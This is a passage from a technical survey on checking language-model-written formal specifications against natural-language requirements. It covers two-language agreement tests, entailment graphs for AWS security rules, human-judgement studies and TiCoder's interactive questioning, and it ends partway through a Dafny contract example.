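Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 tasks from HumanEval+ and 175 from LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. They compared it with voting and with Amrollahi and colleagues' round trip from formula to English and back. Each method could use 30 responses from the model. A specification counted as correct if it accepted every tested right output and rejected at least one wrong output from each buggy program. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct:

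| Benchmark and model | No check | Round trip | Voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 18.3 | 23.8 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 34.9 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking | 41.8 | 70.6 | 62.7 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 8.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 19.5 | 32.6 | 43.7 | 55.6 |
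| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking | 28.1 | 41.1 | 57.9 | 63.9 |

The paper reports relative gains over the strongest alternative of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, averaged over the three model settings. In percentage points, the average gains are about 5 and 14.

Most tasks got no accepted specification. The two-language method accepted at least one for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. The LiveCodeBench results therefore rest on about 15 tasks per model setting. Multiplying each method's coverage by its average correctness per task gives a rough idea of what a user would receive for every 100 tasks:

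| Benchmark and method | Correct | Not shown correct | No specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, voting | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| HumanEval+, two languages | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| LiveCodeBench, voting | 10 | 39 | 51 |
| LiveCodeBench, two languages | 4 | 5 | 91 |

Voting finds more correct specifications but mixes them with many more wrong ones. The two-language method suits users who can handle the remaining tasks another way, though about half of the specifications it produces still fail the tests or get no definite result from the solver.

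Some of the method's advantage may come from abstaining on difficult tasks. A vote that required more than half of the formulas to agree would also abstain more often. In their 2025 work on programs, Dai and colleagues found their method 7% more reliable than a similarly strict vote, so abstention probably isn't the whole explanation.

The accepted specifications were good at catching bugs. On HumanEval+, those that accepted the right outputs rejected an average of 98.6% of the buggy programs, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, where more than half of the buggy programs were real wrong submissions, the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%. However, these percentages leave out specifications that rejected a right output. With Qwen3.6-Flash on LiveCodeBench, every specification that accepted all the right outputs also rejected every buggy program, so the 36% to 44% that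 weren't correct must all have rejected a right output or left the solver undecided about one. For those tasks, agreement did more to rule out overly permissive specifications than overly restrictive ones.

To see whether the structure of the languages matters, Dai and colleagues also split the seeds randomly into two halves and built one language from each, with no conditions on the pair. In relative terms, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15%, or by 34.5% when every task counted equally. Using any two languages is therefore not enough, but this variant dropped both conditions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the differently shaped trees contribute alone.

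A more direct measurement suggests that using two languages has a modest effect on HumanEval+. When two formulas were both wrong, the chance that they were equivalent was 25.2% if both were in ordinary logic and 21.9% if one was in each of the two languages. On LiveCodeBench, the chance fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

The two languages come from the same seeds, so they can still lead the model to the same error. Of the method's 216 failures, 38.9% were wrong acceptances, and in most of these no seed was right. The acceptance rule is also lenient because it requires only one match. If a particular wrong formula made up 10% of the output in each language, it would appear at least once in both sets of ten about 42% of the time. Generating more formulas would raise that figure unless the rule also required more matches.

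### What the solver has to be able to compare

The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as voting and 2.5 times as many as the round trip, mainly because its prompts have to explain the new constructs. A harder limitation is that the solver must be able to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Dai and colleagues used first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" and is the usual input for solvers such as Z3. Even there, in 17.6% of the failures, the method found no match and the solver left at least one comparison unresolved, mostly because it ran out of time.

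Comparing Lean specifications is harder. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, check whether two Lean statements are equivalent by running a fixed set of automatic proof methods. A proof establishes that the statements are equivalent, but they may still be equivalent if the methods find no proof. A vote based on such a check could split a large group of correct formulas into several small ones and let a wrong formula win. Agents completed CLEVER's equivalence proofs for fewer than half of the tasks, which suggests how often this might happen.

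A second formalization can come from a hand-built grammar instead of a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, then uses a solver to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. There is no reason to expect the grammar to repeat the model's mistakes. The method abstains when it can't analyse a sentence completely, but when it gave a verdict, it was almost always right. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it can't express an array element such as a[i] and can't handle task 135. Leong and Barbosa's grammar-based translator had a similar advantage, but its coverage was also limited.

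Formalizations can agree strongly on a question that the requirement leaves open, and the answer they agree on can depend on the language in which the model writes. In Task 154 of HumanEval, a program must check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the task doesn't specify the answer when the word to be rotated is empty. In ordinary logic, 13 of Qwen's 22 valid formulas required "true" for an empty word, as the benchmark does, and two required "false". When Dai and colleagues repeated the task in their two languages, all ten formulas in one required "true", but eight of the ten in the other required "false".

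## What can be guaranteed when a requirement has several readings?

The text of Task 154 doesn't specify what to do with an empty word, so each reading has its own faithful formula. Liu and colleagues count such ambiguity among the main obstacles to formalization. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) gives the example of two requirements for a dialysis machine. They set air-detection thresholds for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. When a model formalized 64 of the machine's requirements five times each, 12 received formulas that differed in meaning.

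People can sometimes manage without settling the question. If one threshold is stricter than the other, an engineer who applies the stricter one at exactly 200 satisfies both readings. A hospital that relies on the machine can count only on the looser one. Each of them needs a formula that is right in one direction:

- A formula that someone enforces must be sufficient, which means that whatever satisfies it also satisfies the requirement.
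- A formula that someone relies on must be necessary, which means that it follows from the requirement.

In a contract, the programmer enforces the postcondition and relies on the precondition. The programmer should therefore avoid a postcondition that is too permissive or a precondition that is too restrictive, since both hide bugs. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) has a matching rule for refining a contract, which allows a stronger guarantee and a looser assumption. The roles are reversed for a caller, who enforces the precondition and relies on the postcondition.

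This approach works less well when the readings conflict. The two readings of "remove duplicates" require different outputs for the same list, so no program can satisfy a postcondition that enforces both. Under both readings, a caller can still rely on the result to contain no number twice and to include every number that occurs exactly once in the input.

### Ordering the candidates by strength

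In *Safe Autoformalization*, Umut Acar and Eli Goldweber of Amazon Web Services (AWS) present a method for finding sufficient and necessary formulas among a model's candidates. Their main example is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Suppose a model proposes four formulas:

| Name | What every request to the service must have |
|---|---|
| TLS+TOKEN | Mutual TLS and a signed token that authorizes payments |
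| TLS+IP | Mutual TLS and an approved network address |
| TLS | Mutual TLS, in which client and server show each other certificates |
| CRED | Any valid credential, such as a password-like key, a token or a certificate |

Each is a statement about all requests. For example, TLS means that for every request r, if r goes to the payment service, then r uses mutual TLS.

A solver finds out which formulas imply which others and arranges them in an entailment graph, with stronger formulas above weaker ones:

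```
TLS+TOKEN     TLS+IP
        \     /
          TLS
           |
          CRED
```

TLS implies CRED because a certificate is a kind of credential. The two formulas at the top are not comparable, since neither implies the other. The solver doesn't need to know what the requirement means to build this graph. (Goldweber had used a similar ordering for the mutants in IronSpec.)

Two searches then move through the graph. The first starts at the top and moves down as long as the weaker formula still guarantees the requirement, returning the weakest sufficient formulas. The second starts at the bottom and moves up as long as the requirement guarantees the stronger formula, returning the strongest necessary formulas.

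The solver can't decide whether to take a step, because that depends on the meaning of the requirement. A language model decides instead, but it only has to judge the difference between two neighbouring formulas. Let u be the stronger formula, v the weaker one, s the requirement on its intended reading, and ctx the context, meaning background facts about the service. The two kinds of step are:

| Step | Difference | The step is right if |
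|---|---|---|
| Down, from u to v | v ∧ ¬u | (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ ctx ⇒ s |
| Up, from v to u | v ⇒ u | s ∧ ctx ⇒ (v ⇒ u) |

For a step down, v ∧ ¬u describes the cases that v allows and u doesn't. The search has already established that every case allowed by u satisfies the requirement, so the model only has to judge the extra cases. For a step up, v ⇒ u describes what u adds to v. The search has already established that the requirement guarantees v, so the model only has to decide whether the requirement also guarantees v ⇒ u.

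The two goals predate language models. According to *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014), Lin formalized weakest sufficient and strongest necessary conditions in 2001. In Lin's setting everything is already a formula, so no step requires interpreting English.

### The payment service in two settings

Suppose first that the service handles credit cards on an open network. Some legitimate requests come from addresses outside any approved list, and the card industry's security standard requires proof that each client is authorized to make payments.

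The downward search skips TLS+IP because no configuration in this setting can satisfy it, and starts at TLS+TOKEN. Stepping down to TLS would also admit configurations in which every request uses mutual TLS but some request has no token. These lack the required proof, so the model rejects the step, and TLS+TOKEN is the weakest sufficient formula. The upward search moves from CRED to TLS and then to TLS+TOKEN because the model judges that the standard requires both the certificate and the token. Both searches end at TLS+TOKEN, so the context determines what "authenticated" means.

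In the second setting, the only background fact is that regulations require at least two independent layers of authentication. TLS+TOKEN and TLS+IP each provide two layers, so both are sufficient, and neither can be weakened to TLS alone, which provides one. The upward search moves from CRED to TLS and stops there, because the regulations don't specify the second layer.

The gap between the results is the region of ambiguity. If φ↓ joins the sufficient formulas with "or" and φ↑ joins the necessary ones with "and", the region is

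φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ ctx.

If the steps were right, any configuration that satisfies φ↓ meets the requirement, and any that fails φ↑ violates it. The candidates don't settle whether configurations that satisfy φ↑ but fail φ↓ meet the requirement. Here, those are the configurations in which every request uses mutual TLS, at least one request lacks a token, and at least one request comes from an unapproved address.

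Acar and Goldweber use this region to ask whether some other second layer would also be acceptable. The region also contains a less obvious case, in which half of the requests carry tokens and the other half come from approved addresses. Every request then has two layers, but the configuration satisfies neither TLS+TOKEN nor TLS+IP, since each formula requires the same second layer for all requests.

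The region depends on the candidates as well as the context. In a longer version of the example, a fifth formula requires credentials only on requests that arrive. On a trusted internal network, the searches then do not settle whether a new service with no checks complies before anyone has contacted it. If the judgements are correct, adding candidates or context can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

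### What the theorems assume

The central theorem guarantees that if every step the model accepts is correct, every formula from the downward search is sufficient and every formula from the upward search is necessary. This holds even if the candidates are poor. If none of them is sufficient, the search should report that it found nothing. A second theorem guarantees that if the model also accepts every correct step, the searches return the weakest sufficient and strongest necessary formulas among the candidates. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs in Lean.

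Wrongly refusing a step only reduces precision, whereas wrongly accepting one can let a violation through. For example, if the model refuses to move down from TLS+TOKEN where mutual TLS would be enough, the service requires an unnecessary token, but every request is still authenticated.

In the second setting, the model appears to be wrong to accept the move up from CRED to TLS. Its reason is that two layers must include something as strong as mutual TLS, but a service could use a signed token and an approved address as its two layers instead. If that is acceptable, the requirement doesn't guarantee customers mutual TLS.

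The theorems also assume that the model judges each step by the reading the user intended. If it consistently follows another reading, the guarantee applies to that reading instead. When neither the text nor the context shows which reading the user intended, the model is certain to avoid wrongly accepting a step only if it rejects every step that fails under at least one plausible reading.

One example is AWS's rule that all methods in an API Gateway stage must have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of a programming interface, and its settings can list methods. Of ten candidate formulas, four required logging for any methods that were listed, so they accepted a stage that listed none. Three others also required the stage to list at least one method. The searches did not move between these two readings in either direction, so the region of ambiguity was exactly the stages with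 no methods. The stricter formula was the sufficient one and matched what AWS intended, but majority voting would have chosen the looser one.

### Tests on cloud security properties

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for AWS configurations. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write ten formulas per rule and to judge each step by a majority of five answers. For 44 rules, all the formulas were equivalent, so every selection method gave the same result. For the other 20, an expert compared each selected formula with the results of deploying conforming and violating configurations on AWS.

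They compared the graph with majority voting and with universal self-consistency, in which a model reads the rule, its context and all the candidates and picks the most consistent one. They also removed the graph and asked the same model, once per candidate, whether that formula alone guaranteed the rule:

| Method | Matched the reference | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
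| Majority voting | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| One question per candidate, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison without the graph is the most informative, because a perfect judge would give the same results either way. In three of the 20 cases, the model approved a weaker formula and rejected a stronger one that implied it, which can't be right. Asking about a specific difference seems to help the model avoid such mistakes.

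Some of the graph's advantage comes from aiming for a sufficient formula, which the two other methods don't do. Voting ignores the context, and the prompt for universal self-consistency doesn't include a request for sufficiency. The sample is also small. A method that gave unsafe results 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of giving none in 20 cases.

For a larger test, Acar and Goldweber made two altered versions of each rule, for a total of 192 statements including the originals. They asked for ten distinct formulas per statement and supplied no context. The candidates disagreed for 152 statements. Voting chose a formula weaker than the graph's own sufficient formulas in 23.7% of these, and universal self-consistency did so in 22.4%. The graph passes this check by construction, so the figures don't show that its formulas were correct. Joining all ten candidates with "and"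 would also pass every time, even if the result were too strict to be useful.

In a separate audit of the graph's selections, the same model flagged 13 of the 152 as possible errors, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three, the model had wrongly accepted a step. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient, but the program returned one anyway because it departs from the theory and assumes that the strongest candidates are sufficient without checking them.

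If the ten count as refusals to answer, at most 149 of the 152 selections (98.0%) were safe. Judged by the formulas the program returned, at most 139 (91.4%) were safe. The three confirmed wrong steps are a lower bound because nobody inspected the selections that the model didn't flag, and the researchers describe the model as too lenient a judge.

Two of the three wrong steps concerned the same encryption setting. The rule requires the value "ENABLED", but the model accepted a formula that also allowed "enabled", which doesn't switch encryption on. The third involved an ambiguous rule. The rule required a particular setting for code placed directly in a configuration and ended with "(Node.js and Python only)". The model interpreted these words as exempting other languages, so the selected formula allowed such code in Java, which AWS doesn't support. Acar and Goldweber call this reading defensible,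 but resolving an ambiguity in the permissive direction is the most important error for the method to avoid.

### How much is a conditional guarantee worth?

Acar and Goldweber partly tested the condition behind their theorem. In the 20 expert-judged cases, the model accepted 30 steps. To check these steps with a solver, the researchers used the expert's chosen formula as the requirement and wrote some of the context as formulas. The solver showed that 22 steps were right and one was wrong, though the wrong one didn't affect the selected formula. It couldn't decide the other seven because they depended on facts still written only in English.

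The share of accepted steps that were right could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 97%. The model gave the same answer all five times on about 86% of the steps it judged, but a model can make the same mistake every time. The searches accepted only 1.5 steps per case on average, and larger graphs could offer more chances for an error.

The evidence that any particular formula is safe therefore comes from the tests, not the theorem. The theorem narrows down what a person would have to review, because only the starting formulas and the accepted steps can make the result unsafe. Across the 20 cases, a person would review the starting formulas and answer 30 questions about specific differences, which is probably easier than judging every candidate as a whole.

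Checking the steps alone wouldn't be enough. Under one AWS rule, a server with a certain network setting must use Nitro-based hardware and a suitable subnet. Given the choice to drop the condition that the configuration name a server type, the model kept it, because the rule requires a particular type. According to the published log, though, the formula with this condition requires only that some type be named, not that it be Nitro-based. This stronger formula therefore also seems too permissive, and a question about the difference between the two formulas can't reveal a fault they share.

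Statistical guarantees don't assume that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates instructions for robots into formulas about the order and timing of events. It scores each formula by back-translation and by agreement among repeated translations, then uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff for accepting it. On average, the system accepts a wrong formula for less than a chosen percentage of all instructions. If that limit is 5% and the system accepts only 10% of its translations, up to half of the accepted ones could still be wrong.

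This guarantee is also conditional, since it assumes that new instructions resemble the examples used to set the cutoff. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, make a similar assumption but build each formula piece by piece, passing uncertain choices to a second model and then, if necessary, to the user. A representative sample can make such an assumption plausible, but it cannot show that a model will never accept a wrong step. However, Wang and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it matches a single reference formula, so someone must already have chosen a reading for every example.

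The region of ambiguity is less well tested than the choice of formula. The solver showed that the region was empty in 13 of the 20 cases and couldn't decide the other seven. Acar and Goldweber haven't yet tested whether asking users about the region helps them choose a reading.

All of these results for entailment graphs concern rules about cloud configurations, where the researchers could deploy an example to see what AWS accepts. Being too strict is also fairly harmless there, since it usually means rejecting a valid configuration. Applying the method to contracts is harder because a contract has two formulas that depend on each other. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q refines one with P′ and Q′ if

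(P′ ⇒ P) ∧ (P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′).

The second part compares the postconditions only on inputs that P′ allows. In the sorted-list search, "any position that holds k" is sufficient if the list has no repeats but too permissive if repeats are allowed. Finding a sufficient postcondition therefore requires knowing the intended precondition, which may itself be in doubt.

Acar and Goldweber conclude that searching for the precondition and the postcondition separately would not be sound, and leave contracts to future work. They also note that a strong postcondition combined with a weak precondition may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the requirement is to find the largest number in a non-empty list. A precondition that allows any list is necessary, and a postcondition that the result be in the list and at least as large as every element is sufficient. No program can satisfy both when the list is empty,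 because there is no element to return.

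## How well can people judge a specification, and what should they be asked?

Most of the methods so far leave some decision to a person. A user of Monty may have to choose which of two assertions is right, and a careful user of an entailment graph would review the steps that the model accepted. People make mistakes in these decisions too. Even the expert reviewers of the Dafny collection labelled at least three weak contracts "strong". Researchers have begun to measure the error rate of human review.

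### Reading assertions in Python

The most direct evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, saw a series of functions with docstrings, drawn from 26 HumanEval functions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, both written by older OpenAI models. The programmers assumed that the function was right and judged whether the postcondition they saw was correct. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right output, even if it also accepted wrong ones.

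The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97.

The widest gap was on a version of the shared-elements task, in which the result must be sorted and contain no repeats. Here are its two postconditions, with shortened names. The input lists are `a` and `b`, and the result is `r`:

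```
# Correct in the study's sense
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in r) and r == sorted(set(r))

# Incorrect
assert r == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and r.count(x) == 1])
```

Of the people who read the upper assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of readers noticed that the lower one is wrong. Suppose `a` is 1, 1, 2 and `b` is 1, 4. The right answer is [1], but the lower assertion rejects it because it finds 1 twice in `a` and builds the list [1, 1]. The condition `r.count(x) == 1` counts copies in the result instead of in `a`, so it doesn't remove repeats, although it looks as if it does.

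The upper assertion isn't faithful either, because it accepts an empty result for any two lists, as GPT-4's Dafny contract for this task did. The participants also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of buggy programs each postcondition catches.

English comments on the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion requires, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% when there was no comment, and confidence was higher. Accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact comments, but not significantly lower than with no comment. An incomplete back-translation shown beside a formula may therefore be worse than none. This finding doesn't directly apply to the back-translation methods described earlier, because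 their readers don't have to judge the formula.

Ten other people talked through five such judgements each. They often matched the clauses of the assertion with those of the docstring, which is a good way to notice a missing condition. In 29 responses they thought the postcondition was wrong, and in 18 of those they worked through an example on which it would fail. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it, so people may never try an example on a postcondition that looks right to them.

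Approval by such readers is weak evidence that a specification is correct. Suppose 36 of 100 specifications are faulty, which was the rate among the Verus specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote and then judged. With the accuracy that Kaufman and Murali measured, programmers would approve about 47 of the 64 good ones and 18 of the 36 faulty ones, so 28% of the approved specifications would still be faulty. Among the specifications that the model itself approved, about 14% were faulty. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and the programmers, who received a $12 gift card, were judging other people's requirements. Someone who knows what they want and depends on the result may read more carefully.

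### What studies of temporal logic add

Several earlier studies concern temporal logic, whose formulas describe sequences of events, such as "the door stays shut until the train stops". In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Given a starting position and a formula, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some of those plans could fail to win, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

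People did best when the formula guaranteed a win. When it also allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right. Such formulas are too permissive, a fault that Kaufman and Murali measured only through ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the thirteen who were familiar with them were equally confident when right and when wrong. Replacing the symbols with indented English or a decision tree didn't improve accuracy, although people preferred the English. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable by humans, and none had tested this on anyone but their authors.

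Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, measured reading and writing separately, using short formulas in linear temporal logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

| Participants | Putting a formula into English | Putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later class | 24% | 47% |

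A common mistake was to read a formula as applying at every moment when it applied only at the start. For example, without an "always", the formula for "if the red light is on, it is on again three steps later" applies only to the first moment. These results favour letting a model write the formula and a person read it, although explaining a formula is a different task from noticing that it is the wrong one.

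Applying these results to preconditions and postconditions is an inference. Ordinary contracts have no "always" or "until", so misconceptions about those words don't carry over, but other mistakes probably do. Some of Greenman and colleagues' participants confused "if x, then y" with "both x and y", as the writers of fifteen CLEVER references did. People tended to accept faulty specifications in both temporal logic and Python, which suggests that the tendency doesn't depend on the notation. Still, Python assertions run as ordinary code, and people may do better or worse with the quantifiers in Dafny and Lean.

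Studies that ask only for approval can't detect a tendency to accept any plausible specification. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people rated specifications that models had based on food-safety law and written in Gherkin, a notation for test scenarios in structured English. They gave 120 ratings each for relevance and completeness. The specifications were rated mostly or fully relevant 95% of the time, and mostly or fully complete 94% of the time. They may have been that good, but readers who accept anything plausible would give similar ratings.

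### Asking about examples

A tool can instead ask the user about particular inputs and outputs. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which does this while generating code. A language model writes candidate programs and candidate tests, where each test has an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks a test that divides the programs as evenly as possible. The user says whether the proposed output is right, TiCoder drops the programs that contradict the answer, and the process repeats.

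If G⁺ is the number of remaining programs that pass test t and G⁻ the number that fail it, the score is

s(t) = min(G⁺, G⁻) ÷ max(G⁺, G⁻),

or 0 if no program passes or fails. Programs that crash on the test don't count.

Take Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, and suppose the model writes four programs:

- A keeps the first copy of each number.
- B keeps one copy of each number and sorts the result.
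- C drops every number that occurs more than once.
- D does the same as C and sorts the result.

| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C, D | none | 0 |
| 3, 1, 3 gives 3, 1 | A | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B | C, D | 1 |

TiCoder prompts the user about the last test. A user who wants to remove every copy of a repeated number answers "no", which eliminates A and B. The next question could be whether 3, 1, 2, 1 should give 3, 2. C returns 3, 2 and D returns 2, 3, so the user's answer eliminates one of them.

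Lahiri gives a postcondition for the reading this user has in mind. With `a` for the input and `r` for the result, it is:

```
assert all(a.count(x) == 1 for x in r)
assert all(x in r for x in a if a.count(x) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and the second requires every such number to be in the result. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the postcondition rejects 1, 2, 3, 4 because 2 occurs twice in the input. It therefore settles which of the two readings applies. But it is still too permissive for most users, since it accepts 1, 1, 3, 4. It also accepts 4, 3, 1, which may or may not matter to them. A stricter version settles both points:

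```
assert r == [x for x in a if a.count(x) == 1]
```

A tool that chooses between contracts has to interpret the user's answers differently from TiCoder. When the user says "yes" to an output, TiCoder drops every program that returns anything else, which is valid only if no other output is right. A tool for contracts should drop only those that reject the approved output, because the requirement may allow other outputs. When the user says "no", it should drop the contracts that accept the output. The approved examples can then become test assertions like those in Faria and colleagues' pipeline.

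### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. The three tasks came from MBPP, a benchmark of beginner-level Python problems. For each task there were five programs, four with bugs and one correct, and participants had to find the correct one. Every participant worked in three ways, one per task. They saw all five programs at once, or first judged two outputs that the tool proposed, or first supplied the outputs for two inputs themselves:

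| | No questions | Judging an output | Supplying an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Each percentage is based on only about 15 attempts. Some of the improvement must come from having fewer programs to compare, because the researchers picked tests that eliminated one or two of the buggy programs, leaving participants who answered correctly with three or four instead of five. The participants were choosing a program, and no experiment has yet shown the same gain for people choosing a contract.

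In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. All participants who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the output 0 agreed that it was right. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half incorrectly wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, where only lowercase letters counted, the tool did propose wrong outputs, such as "true" for "Hello_world", and everyone who judged them rejected them. So people don't accept every proposed output, but the study doesn't show how often they would accept a wrong one that looks right.

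### What each kind of question can reveal

The faulty assertion that only 10% of readers caught shows the advantage of asking about examples, which people can judge without reading any code. Nearly anyone who knows the task would say that the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 should give [1], but the assertion rejects that result. They would also say that an empty result is unacceptable, which exposes the fault in the other assertion.

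But each answer covers only one case. If the tool had asked about 1, 2 and 2, 3 instead, both assertions would have accepted the right answer, [2], and the user would have learned nothing. Someone who understands the formula, which covers every case, may notice a fault that no one thought to test.

When two candidate formulas differ, a solver can often find an input and output on which they disagree. If all the candidates share a mistake, every test that would expose it scores 0, so TiCoder has no basis for choosing one. Correlated errors can therefore defeat both this method and voting. The method does better than voting when the right formula is among the candidates but outnumbered. In task 135, where the common wrong formula won the vote, a user can eliminate that formula, however many votes it had, by saying that -1 is the wrong output for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3.

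Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example behaviours beside a specification, and asking them to choose the right specification from several instead of approving a single one. They didn't test either idea. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), conducted at Bosch, provides some support for using examples. Participants understood inconsistencies between specifications well after seeing explained counterexamples, and most found these clearer than the verification tool's raw output, but the experiment had no control group.

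### Choosing the next question

An even split is a sensible aim because it eliminates half of the candidates whichever answer the user gives. Five such questions could reduce 32 candidates to one. In practice, the first question often achieves the most. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users on 427 MBPP tasks by letting the reference program answer. The share of tasks for which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one question and to 83.7% after five. It could not have risen above 87.4%, because for the other tasks none of the model's 100 programs was correct. These figures are an upper bound for real users, since a reference program never gives a wrong answer. (Monty's simulated users had the same advantage.)

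The score ignores how hard a question is to answer. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of asking for the 100th prime number, which few people could supply without a computer. Asking about a short list is usually better than asking about a long one that divides the candidates slightly more evenly. The score also ignores how much the difference between candidates matters. Someone who only wants to count the remaining numbers may not care whether a program sorts its output, but dropping the repeated numbers could ruin a customer database.

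Lahiri therefore wants tools to rank questions by how many bugs the answers are likely to prevent, and considers this an open problem. Finding points of disagreement also takes a lot of computation for larger tasks, because the model has to write many complete programs before the tool can compare them.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

TiCoder assumes that the user is always right, so one wrong answer permanently eliminates every correct program. Each additional question narrows the choice of programs but adds another chance of this error. If a user answers wrongly 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through five questions without eliminating the correct programs is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

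A tool could instead lower the rank of the candidates that an answer contradicts, without discarding them. If two readings start out equally likely, one answer from this user would make the reading it favours 90% likely, and a second, independent answer for the same reading would raise that to about 99%. Real answers may not be independent, though, because someone who forgets that the missing number can be 0 will probably forget it again with a different list.

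Users also need a way to say that an input is invalid. One MBPP task involves counting the zeros in a list, and its reference program crashes on an empty list. Of 80 distinct candidate programs, 8 passed the proposed test for that list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. This test scored highest, at 8/11, but the simulated user replied "undefined" and TiCoder eliminated nothing. For a contract, the same reply would be useful because it means the precondition should exclude empty lists.

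An answer of "undefined" is different from "I don't know". Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question, since a forced guess may eliminate the right program. A user may also not have decided what they want. If they don't mind whether the numbers come out sorted, the contract should allow both sorted and unsorted output, and a tool that accepts only "yes" or "no" would make the contract too restrictive.

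### Is this less work than reviewing the code?

For short functions, it is hard to dismiss the objection that people who have to review a contract carefully might as well review the program. Kaufman and Murali's participants spent more than two minutes on the average question about a single assertion and missed about half of the incorrect assertions. The stricter postcondition for removing duplicates contains a complete program for the task, so checking it takes the same work as checking that program.

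Contracts save more work when the code is much more complicated than its purpose. The contract for the sorted-list search stays the same however complicated the search becomes, and if the code changes every week, a verifier can check each version against a contract that a person reviewed once. Examples can take even less work to review. In the TiCoder study, answering the questions didn't make the tasks take longer overall. A team can also keep the approved examples as tests for later versions.

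Neither experiment measured whether an hour spent on the contract prevents more bugs than an hour spent on the code, which is what a team would most like to know. Kaufman and Murali asked people only about assertions, and all of Fakhoury and colleagues' participants still had to read the programs.

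## Do the methods carry over from single functions to larger software?

Most of the functions discussed so far take an input, return a result and change nothing else. Larger programs store data and keep changing it. Monty's Java classes and the Defects4J bugs include such code, but most of the benchmarks do not. A contract for stored data needs extra parts that requirements seldom cover.

### What a contract must add for stored data

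Suppose a bank keeps its balances in an array, and the requirement is "Add the amount to account i." A Dafny contract might be:

```
method Deposit(balances: array<int>, i: int, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= i < balances.Length && amount > 0
  modifies balances
  ensures balances[i] == old(balances[i]) + amount
```

`old(balances[i])` is the balance before the call. The `modifies` line lets the method change the array, and Dafny rejects changes to any other existing object. Now suppose the method has this body:

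```
{
  balances[i] := balances[i] + amount;
  if i != 0 { balances[0] := 0; }
}
```

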